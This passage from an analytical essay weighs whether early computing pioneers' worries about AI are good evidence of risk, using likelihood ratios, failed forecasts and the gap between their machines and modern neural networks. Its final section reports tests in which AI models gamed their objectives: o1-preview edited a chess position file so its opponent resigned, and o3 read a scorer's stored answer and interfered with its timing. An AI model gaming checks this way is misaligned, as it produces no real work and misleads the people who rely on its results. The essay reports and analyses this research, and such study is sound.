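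The six men's silence may be slight evidence that they were unworried, since they had decades in which to speak up, and people who are worried are more likely to publish their views than people who aren't. But it isn't enough to count all six as unworried, because most of them spent their careers on technical problems that had nothing to do with the question.

The workshop also tended to attract people who believed in AI, since those who thought the idea absurd had little reason to spend part of a summer on it. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, attributes the field's launch to a shared vision that computers could perform intelligent tasks, rather than to agreement on method. The list is therefore some evidence of how people who believed in AI felt about its dangers, but very little evidence of how many well-informed people believed in AI.

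A campaigner could fairly reply that anybody listing the greatest founders of computing, without knowing their views on danger, would probably include Turing and Wiener. That makes the selection less suspicious than picking any three worried people out of 67. But the same list would include von Neumann, who left no sign of worrying about AI in particular, and Shannon. Of those four, only Wiener is a clear case of worry, since Turing may have looked forward to the machines.

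### Who got the worry from whom

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The extra copies add no evidence because they all repeat the same reports. Ten newspapers that had each sent a reporter to the scene would provide much better evidence because their reports would be independent.

Two people's worries count as independent evidence if, once we know whether the risk is real, learning that one of them worried does not help us to guess whether the other did. In symbols, if the risk is real,

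P(both worry | risk real) = P(first worries | risk real) × P(second worries | risk real)

and the same equation must hold if it is not. The two people may be friends. What breaks the equation is anything other than the truth that would push both towards the same opinion, such as a conversation, a book or a fashion.

The worried pioneers shared sources and knew one another. Turing and Good had talked about thinking machines and chess programs at Bletchley Park, so Good can hardly have been new to the subject in 1965. Turing and Wiener both cited Samuel Butler, and they discussed cybernetics when Wiener visited England in 1947.

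Michie belonged to the same circle. He joined the Bletchley conversations about machines and chess, and Powell describes him and Good as best friends there. In 1972 he put Good's paper on the reading list at Villa Serbelloni and then asked 67 computer scientists about a "takeover". His respondents may have made up their own minds, and many had perhaps never read Good. But Michie wrote the question after thirty years of hearing about clever machines from Turing and Good, so the poll is not a fully independent check on their views.

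They all shared a culture full of stories about rebellious machines. Time's *The Mind in the Machine*, an essay from the early 1980s, traces the fear from Butler through Čapek to Isaac Asimov, and describes a genre in which machines are always about to take command of the world. Most of Michie's respondents would have grown up with such stories. If the stories made the respondents more inclined to worry, that influence was common to all of them and would have been there whether or not the danger was real.

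The pioneers reached their conclusions by different routes. Wiener's argument depended on machines' speed and badly chosen purposes, while Good's depended on machines that could design better machines. Neither man could have copied his argument from Butler or from the other's published work, which is some evidence that each thought for himself. This evidence is limited, because people who begin with a conclusion and then look for reasons may also find different reasons. Wiener and Good were probably partly independent, but there is no way to measure how independent they were.

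### Weighing the voices in decibans

At Bletchley Park, Turing and Good turned each likelihood ratio into a score, in a unit called the deciban:

decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 scores 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 scores about 3, and a ratio of 1 scores 0. Evidence against a claim has a negative score. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding decibans, so the codebreakers could add up the scores of their clues, as long as the clues were independent.

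The same method can be applied to the pioneers, but only with invented inputs. Suppose a pioneer has a probability of 0.5 of voicing worry if AI risk is real and 0.3 if it is not. One worried voice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7, which is 2.2 decibans. A pioneer who does not voice worry has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, which is −1.5 decibans. A reader who starts by giving the risk a 10 per cent chance of being real has starting odds of 1 to 9.

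If Turing, Wiener and Good count as three independent worried voices, the combined ratio is 1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67, or about 4.6, which is 6.7 decibans. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 4.6:9, taking the probability from 10 per cent to 34 per cent. That is a large change for three quotations. If Turing and Good count as one voice and Wiener as another, the probability rises only to 24 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody searched through 67 people for three who were worried. With these probabilities, he would expect to find about 34 worried people if the risk is real and about 20 if it is not. The chance of finding fewer than three is about 2 in 100 million if there is no risk, and even smaller if there is. He was practically certain to find three either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1 and the reader should stay at 10 per cent. The same three quotations are no longer evidence,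 because of how he found them.

A less thorough search weakens the evidence less. If the campaigner looked at only six people and found that at least three were worried, the ratio is about 2.6, and the probability rises to 22 per cent. A reader who finds three quotations in a campaign leaflet therefore needs to know how many people the campaigner passed over, but leaflets don't include that number.

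Using the whole poll avoids the searching problem but creates a worse one. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that all 67 people answered the takeover question and that 33 were worried. If every answer is independent, the 33 worried people add about 73 decibans and the other 34 subtract about 50. The likelihood ratio is then about 225, which raises the reader's probability from 10 per cent to 96.

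It would be absurd to become nearly certain of AI risk because of what the early computing pioneers thought. Half of them considered the risk negligible, and none had seen a machine remotely capable of taking over anything.

If the 67 instead count as only four independent opinions, two worried and two not, because of their shared training, reading and gossip, the ratio falls to 1.4, or 1.5 decibans, and the probability rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The four Dartmouth participants with fairly clear views also happen to split two and two, so they would give the same result if their views were independent.

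| Evidence (all inputs illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worried voice | 1.7 | 2.2 | 16% |
| Three independent worried voices | 4.6 | 6.7 | 34% |
| Three worried people found by searching 67 | about 1 | about 0 | 10% |
| 33 of 67 worried, all independent | about 225 | 23.5 | 96% |
| The same 67 counted as four voices, evenly split | 1.4 | 1.5 | 14% |

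The starting figure of 10 per cent affects the last column but not the strength of the evidence. Three independent voices would raise a reader's estimate from 1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 82 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on two other assumptions.

The more obvious of them is the pair of probabilities. An even split strongly favours the risk only because 0.5 is the share of pioneers expected to worry if the risk is real. Suppose that pioneers are generally more anxious, and voice worry with probability 0.7 if the risk is real and 0.5 if it is not. The gap is still 0.2, and three independent voices still favour the risk by a ratio of 2.7. But the same poll of 67 people now counts against the risk by a factor of about 525, because an even split is what we would expect if the risk were not real. Nobody knows which pair is closer to the truth.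 Finding out would require knowing how often computer scientists worry about dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

The number of independent voices matters just as much. Survey statisticians have a rough formula for it. If the answers of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*, beyond what the truth itself explains, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

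independent ones. A correlation of 0.24 reduces 67 people to four. A correlation of 0.05, which sounds negligible, reduces them to about 16, and 16 voices that split evenly would raise the probability from 10 per cent to 31. Nobody has measured the correlation among Michie's respondents. Among people in one small field, many of whom had studied or worked together, 0.24 is not an outlandish guess, and at that level asking more of them would hardly have helped. A thousand answers would still have been worth only about four.

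## Do their wrong dates discredit the worry?

Several pioneers predicted when machines would reach particular levels of ability. Most of those dates have passed, and nearly all the forecasts were too early, some by decades. Critics reasonably ask why anyone should trust these people about the dangers of a technology when they misjudged its progress so badly.

Writers have misquoted or misdated several of the best-known forecasts, or quoted them out of context, so the record is less clear than either side usually admits.

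### Turing's errors in both directions

Turing made his most famous forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he described a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years machines would do so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. In other words, machines would fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. Copeland notes in *The Essential Turing* that some writers have reversed the figures and reported that Turing expected machines to fool people 70 per cent of the time.

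Machines met Turing's standard roughly 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people talked to a human and a machine at once for five minutes and then said which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time. But Turing's standard was only 30 per cent, which is fairly low. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23 per cent.

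Turing thought that 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes, would be enough. Ordinary home computers had that much by about 2000, so the hardware arrived on time, but nobody knew how to write the program. Jones and Bergen's participants took LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56 per cent of the time. At 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fill about 6,500 times as much storage as Turing allowed.

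Turing does not seem to have held his dates very firmly. In May 1951 he told BBC listeners that by the end of the century, about fifty years away, it would probably be "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's, a bolder forecast than the one in his paper. In a BBC discussion eight months later, in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

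Copeland thinks Turing's 1952 forecast was about a more substantial success than his 1950 one. That may be right, since Turing mentioned no time limit in 1952 and perhaps imagined a much longer interrogation. But if a five-minute conversation is a fair test, the date he gave in 1950 was about 25 years too early and the one he gave in 1952 was at least 27 years too late.

Turing's later date has misled people too. An Oxford University Press post about Turing and evil AI cited his "at least 100 years" to argue that the time to plan for dangerous AI was far off, and said there was no reason to doubt his predictions. Jones and Bergen published their results about seven years later.

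### Simon's ten years and his twenty

Herbert Simon made the field's most notorious forecasts at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) wrote the speech together and published it in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value.

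Simon also made a fourth prediction, about psychology, which people sometimes quote in a form that makes it almost trivially true. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives it as the prediction that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", but many theories were already qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a book chapter on Simon, give the full wording, which ends "about the characteristics of computer programs". They add that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech, so his contemporaries did not simply believe him.

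The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction took nearly as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that counts as important only on a generous view. AI systems have since proved far more important results. The prediction about psychology never came true.

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also found that it sounds less extreme in context. Simon expected people to keep working wherever machines had the smallest advantage over them, for example in operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Machines might be able to do these jobs, but they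 would be more useful elsewhere. Even so, his claim about what machines could technically do was wrong in 1980, and in 2026 it is not yet true of much physical work.

Simon's errors hurt the reputation of early AI research, but they do not directly discredit the worry about control, because he left no clear sign of sharing it. Good's and Minsky's forecasts are more relevant to that worry.

### Good's receding machine

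Good revised his date several times, and Muehlhauser has collected the estimates. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if anyone built one in the next century. That put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the whole process, including the explosive growth of science that would follow, in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He was vaguer in his 1965 paper, calling an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years.

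In 1962 Good thought the machine was 16 years away, and in 1970 he thought it was 24 years away. His last range ended in 2004. No known machine yet far surpasses the cleverest people at *every* intellectual activity, as his definition requires, although AI systems now outdo them at some.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, emphasised its dangers as well as its promise, and suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. The proposal was sensible even if the machine was sixty years away, but the early date made it seem more urgent.

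### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Minsky's undisputed forecasts are optimistic but not wild. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any had. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was plainly wrong if a generation is 25 or 30 years.

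The disputed forecast is much more extreme. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach that this was a little wishful, and many suggested 15 years instead.

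Most of Minsky's alarming remarks come from the same article. He feared that "the spiral could get out of control" once computers could design better computers. He thought it would be hard to unplug a system that ran a country's economy or defences, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and because the Russians were only about three years behind. The line about machines keeping us as pets comes shortly afterwards.

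Minsky denied the three-to-eight-year forecast as soon as he saw it in print, and in a book from 1997 he called it "made up". According to Muehlhauser, Minsky said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he had been. But Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot that Darrach described rolling down a corridor, also complained. He said that his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, and that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

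Critics like to quote the predicted date from this article, and campaigners like to quote the remark about pets. Both quotations depend on the same unreliable reporter, so neither side can fairly accept one and reject the other. Minsky's own writing is better evidence of both his overoptimism (in his 1967 book) and his worry (in his 1984 afterword to Vinge's story).

### Wiener's slump

In 1950 Wiener wrongly predicted that automation would cause enough unemployment to make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". The forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* compares this forecast with US unemployment, which was around 6 per cent when he was writing and around 7 per cent in later decades, against 20 per cent in the Depression. The post calls his predictions naive. It suggests that he relied on one seemingly strong argument, that employers would fire anyone a machine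 could replace, and ignored the ways economies create new work.

A reader replied that Wiener gave no date and was describing a time when machines could do any job an average person could, which had not yet arrived. Wiener did write in 1948 about what would happen once this second industrial revolution was complete. But in 1950 he called the coming unemployment "perfectly clear", and he had already gone to union leaders about it, so he probably did not think it was generations away.

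| Forecast | Due | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | Met by 2025 |
| Turing, 1950: people can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Common now, but some people still object |
| Turing, 1952: no machine stands a chance, with no questions barred, for at least 100 years | 2052 or later | Probably too late by decades |
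| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is chess champion | 1967 | Met in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Met, in 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Met eventually, though critics disagree about how well |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or about programs | 1967 | Wrong |
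| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong; still untrue of much physical work |
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it): average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973–1978 | Wrong |
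| Wiener, 1950: unemployment far worse than in the 1930s | no date | Has not happened so far |

### Did any of them call superintelligence imminent?

Dafoe and Russell state that none of their four pioneers had called superintelligence imminent. This is true of Turing, who allowed a thousand years for machines to surpass people, and of Wiener, who gave no date.

It is hard to argue that Good did not think the intelligence explosion was imminent. Whether 16 years counts as imminent depends partly on what the word means, but the dispute with Etzioni supplied a standard, because he had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Good's central guesses, made in 1959, 1962 and 1970, were about 20, 16 and 24 years away, all within that limit. His 1962 forecast included the explosion as well as clever machines.

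Minsky clearly predicted imminent superintelligence only if Darrach quoted him accurately in *Life*. In 1961 Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass us within a lifetime, and his 1967 forecast was about machines that could do most of what human intellects do, which isn't quite superintelligence. In the *Life* quotation, he expected machines to have incalculable powers within about nine years.

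Their broader point still holds. They asked whether we should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts think they are more than 25 years away, and gave climate change as an example of a distant risk that people rightly take seriously. But their sentence is inaccurate. Two of the four avoided calling superintelligence imminent, one came close to doing so, and one may have been misquoted.

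### Were early researchers rash as a group?

Michie's poll suggests that the generation as a whole was less reckless than its famous forecasts make it look. The poll also asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

The median answer was fifty years, which meant 2022. Grace pointed out in 2015 that later surveys typically had a shorter median, of thirty to forty years. Fifty years was also a respectable guess, since machines did not have adult human intelligence in 2022 but outperformed most adults at many kinds of thinking by late 2026. The respondents who chose fifty years were wrong by much less than Good or Simon, and those who chose more than fifty may have been right. The poll offered only about five answers, so some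 people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up.

The poll came 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, when researchers had already had some disappointments, so it cannot show what they thought in 1960. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But some people were cautious even then. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel discussion to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" Shannon agreed with much of what Pierce said, and in 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from imitating the brain's neurons within a decade or two.

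A larger collection of forecasts looked worse. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onwards, which MIRI had paid people to gather. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years after the date they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that then-current predictions looked like the ones that had already failed, and that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would mean that expertise did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive.

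AI Impacts later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had read one column as a record of who was an expert, when it recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The study had therefore not compared the experts with anyone, though this doesn't mean that the experts' predictions were any good.

The collection also provides little evidence about the pioneers. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser sorted from it, only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Most of the rest came from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s and from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection also consists mainly of public statements, and people who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to speak publicly about it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications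 contained nothing about how fast the field would reach human-level intelligence. This suggests that the field as a whole was not rash, at least by 1972, although a few of its most quotable researchers were.

### What a wrong date leaves standing

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion for energy within two decades. He said this would permanently solve the world's energy problems because the oceans contain an enormous supply of heavy hydrogen to use as fuel. His date was badly wrong, but he was right about the fuel supply. His conclusion that the energy problem would disappear is less secure, because it assumed that fusion would be affordable. Since he expected fusion by 1975, he had probably underestimated how difficult, and therefore how expensive, it would be.

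Much of the pioneers' worry is similar to the claim about hydrogen. A conditional warning says that *if* machines surpass us, control is in danger, and a delay in the "if" does not refute it. In probabilities:

P(machines surpass us and we lose control) = P(machines surpass us) × P(we lose control | machines surpass us)

Suppose a reader in 1965 accepted a 60 per cent chance of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and a 25 per cent chance of losing control of such a machine if one were built. The reader would then have put the risk of losing control by 2000 at 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent. On 1 January 2001 the reader would know that this had not happened, but would have learned almost nothing about the 25 per cent, because no ultraintelligent machine had been built.

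A missed deadline also does not show that the predicted machine will never be built. Bostrom argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the failure of some past predictions is not a good reason to conclude that AI is impossible, or even that it will take thousands of years. In 1987, for example, twenty years after Simon's deadline for chess, someone might have concluded that computers would never beat the world champion, but one did ten years later.

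But the two factors in the formula may draw on the same judgement, and in Good's case they clearly did. Alongside his 1962 forecast, he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but only "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design a better machine. The assumption that the last steps are cheap supports both the early date and the intelligence explosion. If progress through the human range is slow and expensive, the case for each is weaker.

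The machine's failure to appear therefore counts against Good's view of the difficulty. Suppose that a reader in 1965 thought Good's view and a gloomier one equally likely, and that the chance of the machine appearing by 2000 was 60 per cent on Good's view and 10 per cent on the gloomier one. The probability that it would not appear was then 0.4 on Good's view and 0.9 on the other, so the likelihood ratio is 0.44, or −3.5 decibans. The probability that Good was right about the difficulty falls from 50 per cent to 31 per cent.

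Good's 1962 guess of 16 years was too short by a factor of at least four, since 64 years have now passed. If he misjudged the speed of self-improvement by the same factor, a rise that he pictured taking one year would take at least four. That would still be very fast by the standards of governments, but it would give people time to notice trouble and correct it. However, Good missed his date while slow human researchers were doing the work, and his argument concerns what happens when machines take over the research. The delay is a reason to be less sure of a rapid takeoff, but it doesn't rule one out.

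Turing's statement about machines taking control also depends on his judgement of difficulty, because he said that machine thinking, once started, would not take long to outstrip us. His record is less damaging than Good's because he erred in both directions, which suggests that he was guessing rather than consistently optimistic.

Wiener's main warning, about fast machines with the wrong purpose, hardly depends on when those machines are built. His failed forecast about unemployment is a bigger problem than any wrong date would be, because he saw how machines would displace workers but overlooked how the rest of society would adapt. His warning about control might share that weakness, since the owners of fast machines can also adapt, by slowing them down or adding checks after the first accidents. Wiener's answer was that some mistakes leave nobody in a position to learn from them.

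### The trouble with giving no date

Wiener cautiously gave no date, which makes his warning very hard to refute, so the fact that no one has refuted it does not make it more credible. Turing's "within the next millennium" runs until 2951, and because he added "if it comes at all", he would not strictly be wrong even if it had not come by then. Good publicly gave a date that could be proved wrong, and readers learned something when it was.

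An undated warning is also a poor guide to what anyone should do. Good's proposed association made sense in 1970 if the machine might arrive by 1984, but perhaps less sense if it was a century off, because its members would have known very little about the machines they were preparing for. Wiener gave no forecast, so anyone who quotes him to show that governments must act *now* needs one from another source.

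The pioneers who gave the rashest dates were also not consistently the ones who worried most. Good made rash predictions and eventually became worried. But Wiener was worried and gave no date for machines surpassing people, Simon made rash predictions and seems not to have worried about control, and Shannon was careful about dates and thought a takeover was a remote possibility. If excitement about fast progress caused the fear of machines, Simon should have been very worried.

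## Does it matter that they never saw modern AI?

Turing wrote in 1950 that the computer then working at Manchester could be in about 2^165,000 different states, which means it stored roughly 165,000 binary digits, or 20 kilobytes. A single phone photograph can take up a hundred times as much. Critics reasonably doubt that anyone who knew only machines like that could have known much about the AI of 2026. Turing, Wiener and Good may have had the wrong machine in mind altogether, which would be a more basic error than getting the date wrong.

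### The machines they had in mind

Turing's picture of AI was close to the modern one. In the same paper he suggested that people should write a program to imitate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that it would be easy to program and the rest could be taught. He had taught one "child machine" a few things, though he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil, as he also said in his later radio talk. In a 1948 report, which stayed unpublished for twenty years, he had described randomly connected networks of simple units that an experimenter could train.

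Wiener's examples were 1950s checkers programs that could learn. Good imagined a much more ambitious, ultraintelligent machine. He thought it would need a huge number of parts working at once, as in a brain, and suggested that many of them might carry tiny short-range radio transmitters.

Most of the computer scientists whom Michie polled in 1972 knew a different kind of AI, now called symbolic AI. A programmer who wanted a machine to stack toy blocks would write down, in symbols, that a block can support another block and that a pyramid cannot. The machine then reasoned from such rules. Michie had also worked on learning, and in 1961 he built a device from 304 matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses.

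Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The function might, for example, replace any negative total with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The weights start out random, so the network at first produces nonsense. To train a language model, a computer repeatedly shows the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and works out whether raising each weight a little would make the error larger or smaller. It then corrects every weight slightly:

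new weight = old weight − step size × (rise in error per unit rise in the weight)

After a huge number of corrections, the network predicts text well. Developers then give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the weights again so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

Wiener would have recognised the principle, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program also chose its moves by a weighted sum. But Samuel's program used 16 factors at a time, from a list of 38 that he had drawn up himself, whereas a large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights. Training shapes both the layers that detect patterns in the text and the layers that use them, so nobody gives the model a list of factors. Wiener had warned that learning would deprive a machine's designer of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which it reached its conclusions. This is truer of neural networks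 than it was of checkers programs, since a network's developers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain an answer.

### Which warnings depend on the machine?

Wiener's main warning depends least on the technology of his time. It applies to any system that pursues a measure of success faster than people can check its actions, whether a bottle factory or a language model. His point about unforeseen tactics also assumes that the machine learns. Most symbolic programs did not, so the point fits the AI of 2026 better than the AI of 1972.

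Turing expected thinking machines to surpass us because they would not die and could learn from one another. Both reasons apply to any software that people can copy and connect, however it works inside.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends more on how the machine is designed. If a machine's intelligence consisted of rules in a program, a clever machine might improve itself by rewriting them. A better neural network usually requires another training run, which takes a lot of chips, electricity and data. AI can speed up the research before the run, but the speed of the whole cycle also depends on the resources the run needs, which Good had no way of knowing in 1965.

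Wiener's comparison with clever slaves is the least secure of these arguments because it depends on the machine having something like wishes of its own. The checkers programs and the symbolic programs had none. Researchers still disagree about whether trained networks have them, and knowing how the weights change during training does not answer the question.

Wiener compared machines with the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. This comparison fits modern language models poorly, because they are fairly good at working out what people mean. If such a model ends up with the wrong purpose, the scores developers used in training are a more likely source than a misunderstood request, since a model can learn to earn a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

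### Can people be right about machines they never imagined?

Powell argues that the researchers who met at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 made accurate predictions, but not because of their technical expertise. She points out that courts now use algorithms to predict whether offenders will reoffend, that competition in AI has become cut-throat, and that researchers are looking for ways to explain incomprehensible programs. The group had expected such problems to come from symbolic AI, but the field later largely abandoned that approach, and the harms came from "new methods which they had not considered". Powell suggests a political explanation. Governments and corporations have continued to influence research since the 1970s, so ruthless competition was likely whatever form the machines took.

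Her argument works well for competition, where knowledge of programming was never much help. Incomprehensible programs are a harder case. The Serbelloni group feared that people would lose track of systems too complex to follow, and that has happened, but trained networks are hard to understand largely because nobody wrote their inner workings. The group deserves a little credit for predicting the outcome, but since it expected a different cause, its success is not a good reason to rely on its other predictions.

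However, "had not considered" is too strong. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated a simple neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of such networks in 1969, and Michie invited Papert to Villa Serbelloni, though he could not attend. AI researchers in 1972 knew about neural networks and many expected little from them, which arguably reflects worse on their technical judgement than ignorance would.

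A defender of the pioneers can reply that a prediction is stronger if it comes true after the technology has changed completely. Suppose somebody had said in 1800 that any vehicle much faster than a horse would kill careless pedestrians. He would have been right about trains and later about cars without knowing how either worked. His prediction would have been more likely to be right than one about steam boilers, because it needed fewer assumptions.

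Some consequences of a technology depend on its details. The psychologist Richard Gregory, whose paper Michie used to explain the theme of the conference, gave the example of horse-drawn buses, which led builders to put up poor housing in hard-to-drain valleys, where residents fell ill. Nobody could have predicted that from the general idea of a bus. Neural networks may also have consequences that depend on their details, and the pioneers are no guide to those.

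The defender's reply is good, but it makes the prediction more credible by making the predictor's expertise less relevant. For example, people don't need an engineer to tell them that fast vehicles are dangerous. Wiener is a partial exception because his expertise was in the theory of control, which applies to guns, nerves and neural networks. Powell's argument is therefore weaker against him than against researchers whose expertise was in symbolic programs.

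None of Powell's three examples involves machines escaping human control with catastrophic results. The Serbelloni group has had no success on AI risk itself that would need explaining.

### Wiener's prediction, 65 years later

Wiener wrote in 1960 that the tactics of learning machines "may be quite unforeseen". The stronger claim that they "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers" comes from the article's subheading, which an editor may have written. Wiener also predicted that a machine might win on points while sacrificing what its owners wanted. Two sets of tests from 2025 are close enough to his examples to serve as a check.

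The first example is *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The models could type commands on the computer that ran the game. A model that played fairly would almost certainly lose. According to *Time* magazine, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and succeeded in 6 per cent. It usually cheated by editing the file that recorded the position of the pieces, so that Stockfish faced a hopeless position and resigned. In one game the model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". DeepSeek's R1 tried to cheat in 11 per cent of its games. Two older models tried only after the researchers hinted that normal play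 would not work.

The checkers program Wiener discussed surprised its maker with legal moves, while o1-preview changed the board. But Palisade was looking for this behaviour, and gave the models an opponent they could not beat and a file they could edit. The instruction was also ambiguous, since it did not forbid tampering. A person given the same instruction would know that chess has rules, but might wonder whether the exercise was really a test of hacking.

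The second set of results is better evidence, because nobody had designed the tests to tempt the models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, was testing their skill at programming and research. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30 per cent, on a set of research tasks. On a larger and more varied set, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7 per cent. METR thought the difference probably arose because o3 could see the whole scoring procedure in the research tasks.

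In one task, o3 had to write code that would do a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring program worked out the right answer in advance to check the result. O3's code searched the scoring program's memory, found the answer there and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that the scoring program could not measure how long the code took. This met the goal as literally stated, a correct answer in very little measured time, but produced nothing that anyone could use.

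Both results support Wiener's claim that learning machines find strategies their makers did not intend, and they come from a kind of machine he never saw. METR reports that the models could recognise that users did not want this behaviour, and disowned it when asked, so literal-mindedness, the problem in Wiener's folk tales, does not explain it. Nobody was harmed, because the researchers could read what the models had done and discard the scores. The tests therefore did not examine the other half of Wiener's warning, that people may be unable to stop such machines in time.

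Wiener's prediction has one advantage over a recent one. He published it 65 years earlier, when no one knew how machines would learn in 2025, so he cannot have tailored it to the results. A theory that someone adjusts to fit the evidence will fit whether or not it is true.

However, Wiener already had an example of unforeseen tactics, so that part of his prediction was an extrapolation. The other part, about purposes, had come true long before 2025. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the race. The tests by Palisade and METR show that the problem persists in much more capable systems, but they should not each count as a new success for Wiener's prediction. People also remember his successful predictions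 better than his failed ones, such as mass unemployment.

The date of a prediction affects how much we should trust the person who made it, but not how strongly the result supports AI risk. That depends on the result's likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that models would have a 0.95 probability of cheating on tests like these if AI risk is real and 0.8 if it is not, because flawed scoring systems reward cheating either way. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2. A reader who started with a 10 per cent probability that AI risk is real would move to about 12 per cent, whether or not Wiener had made his prediction.

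### Witnesses who know the machines

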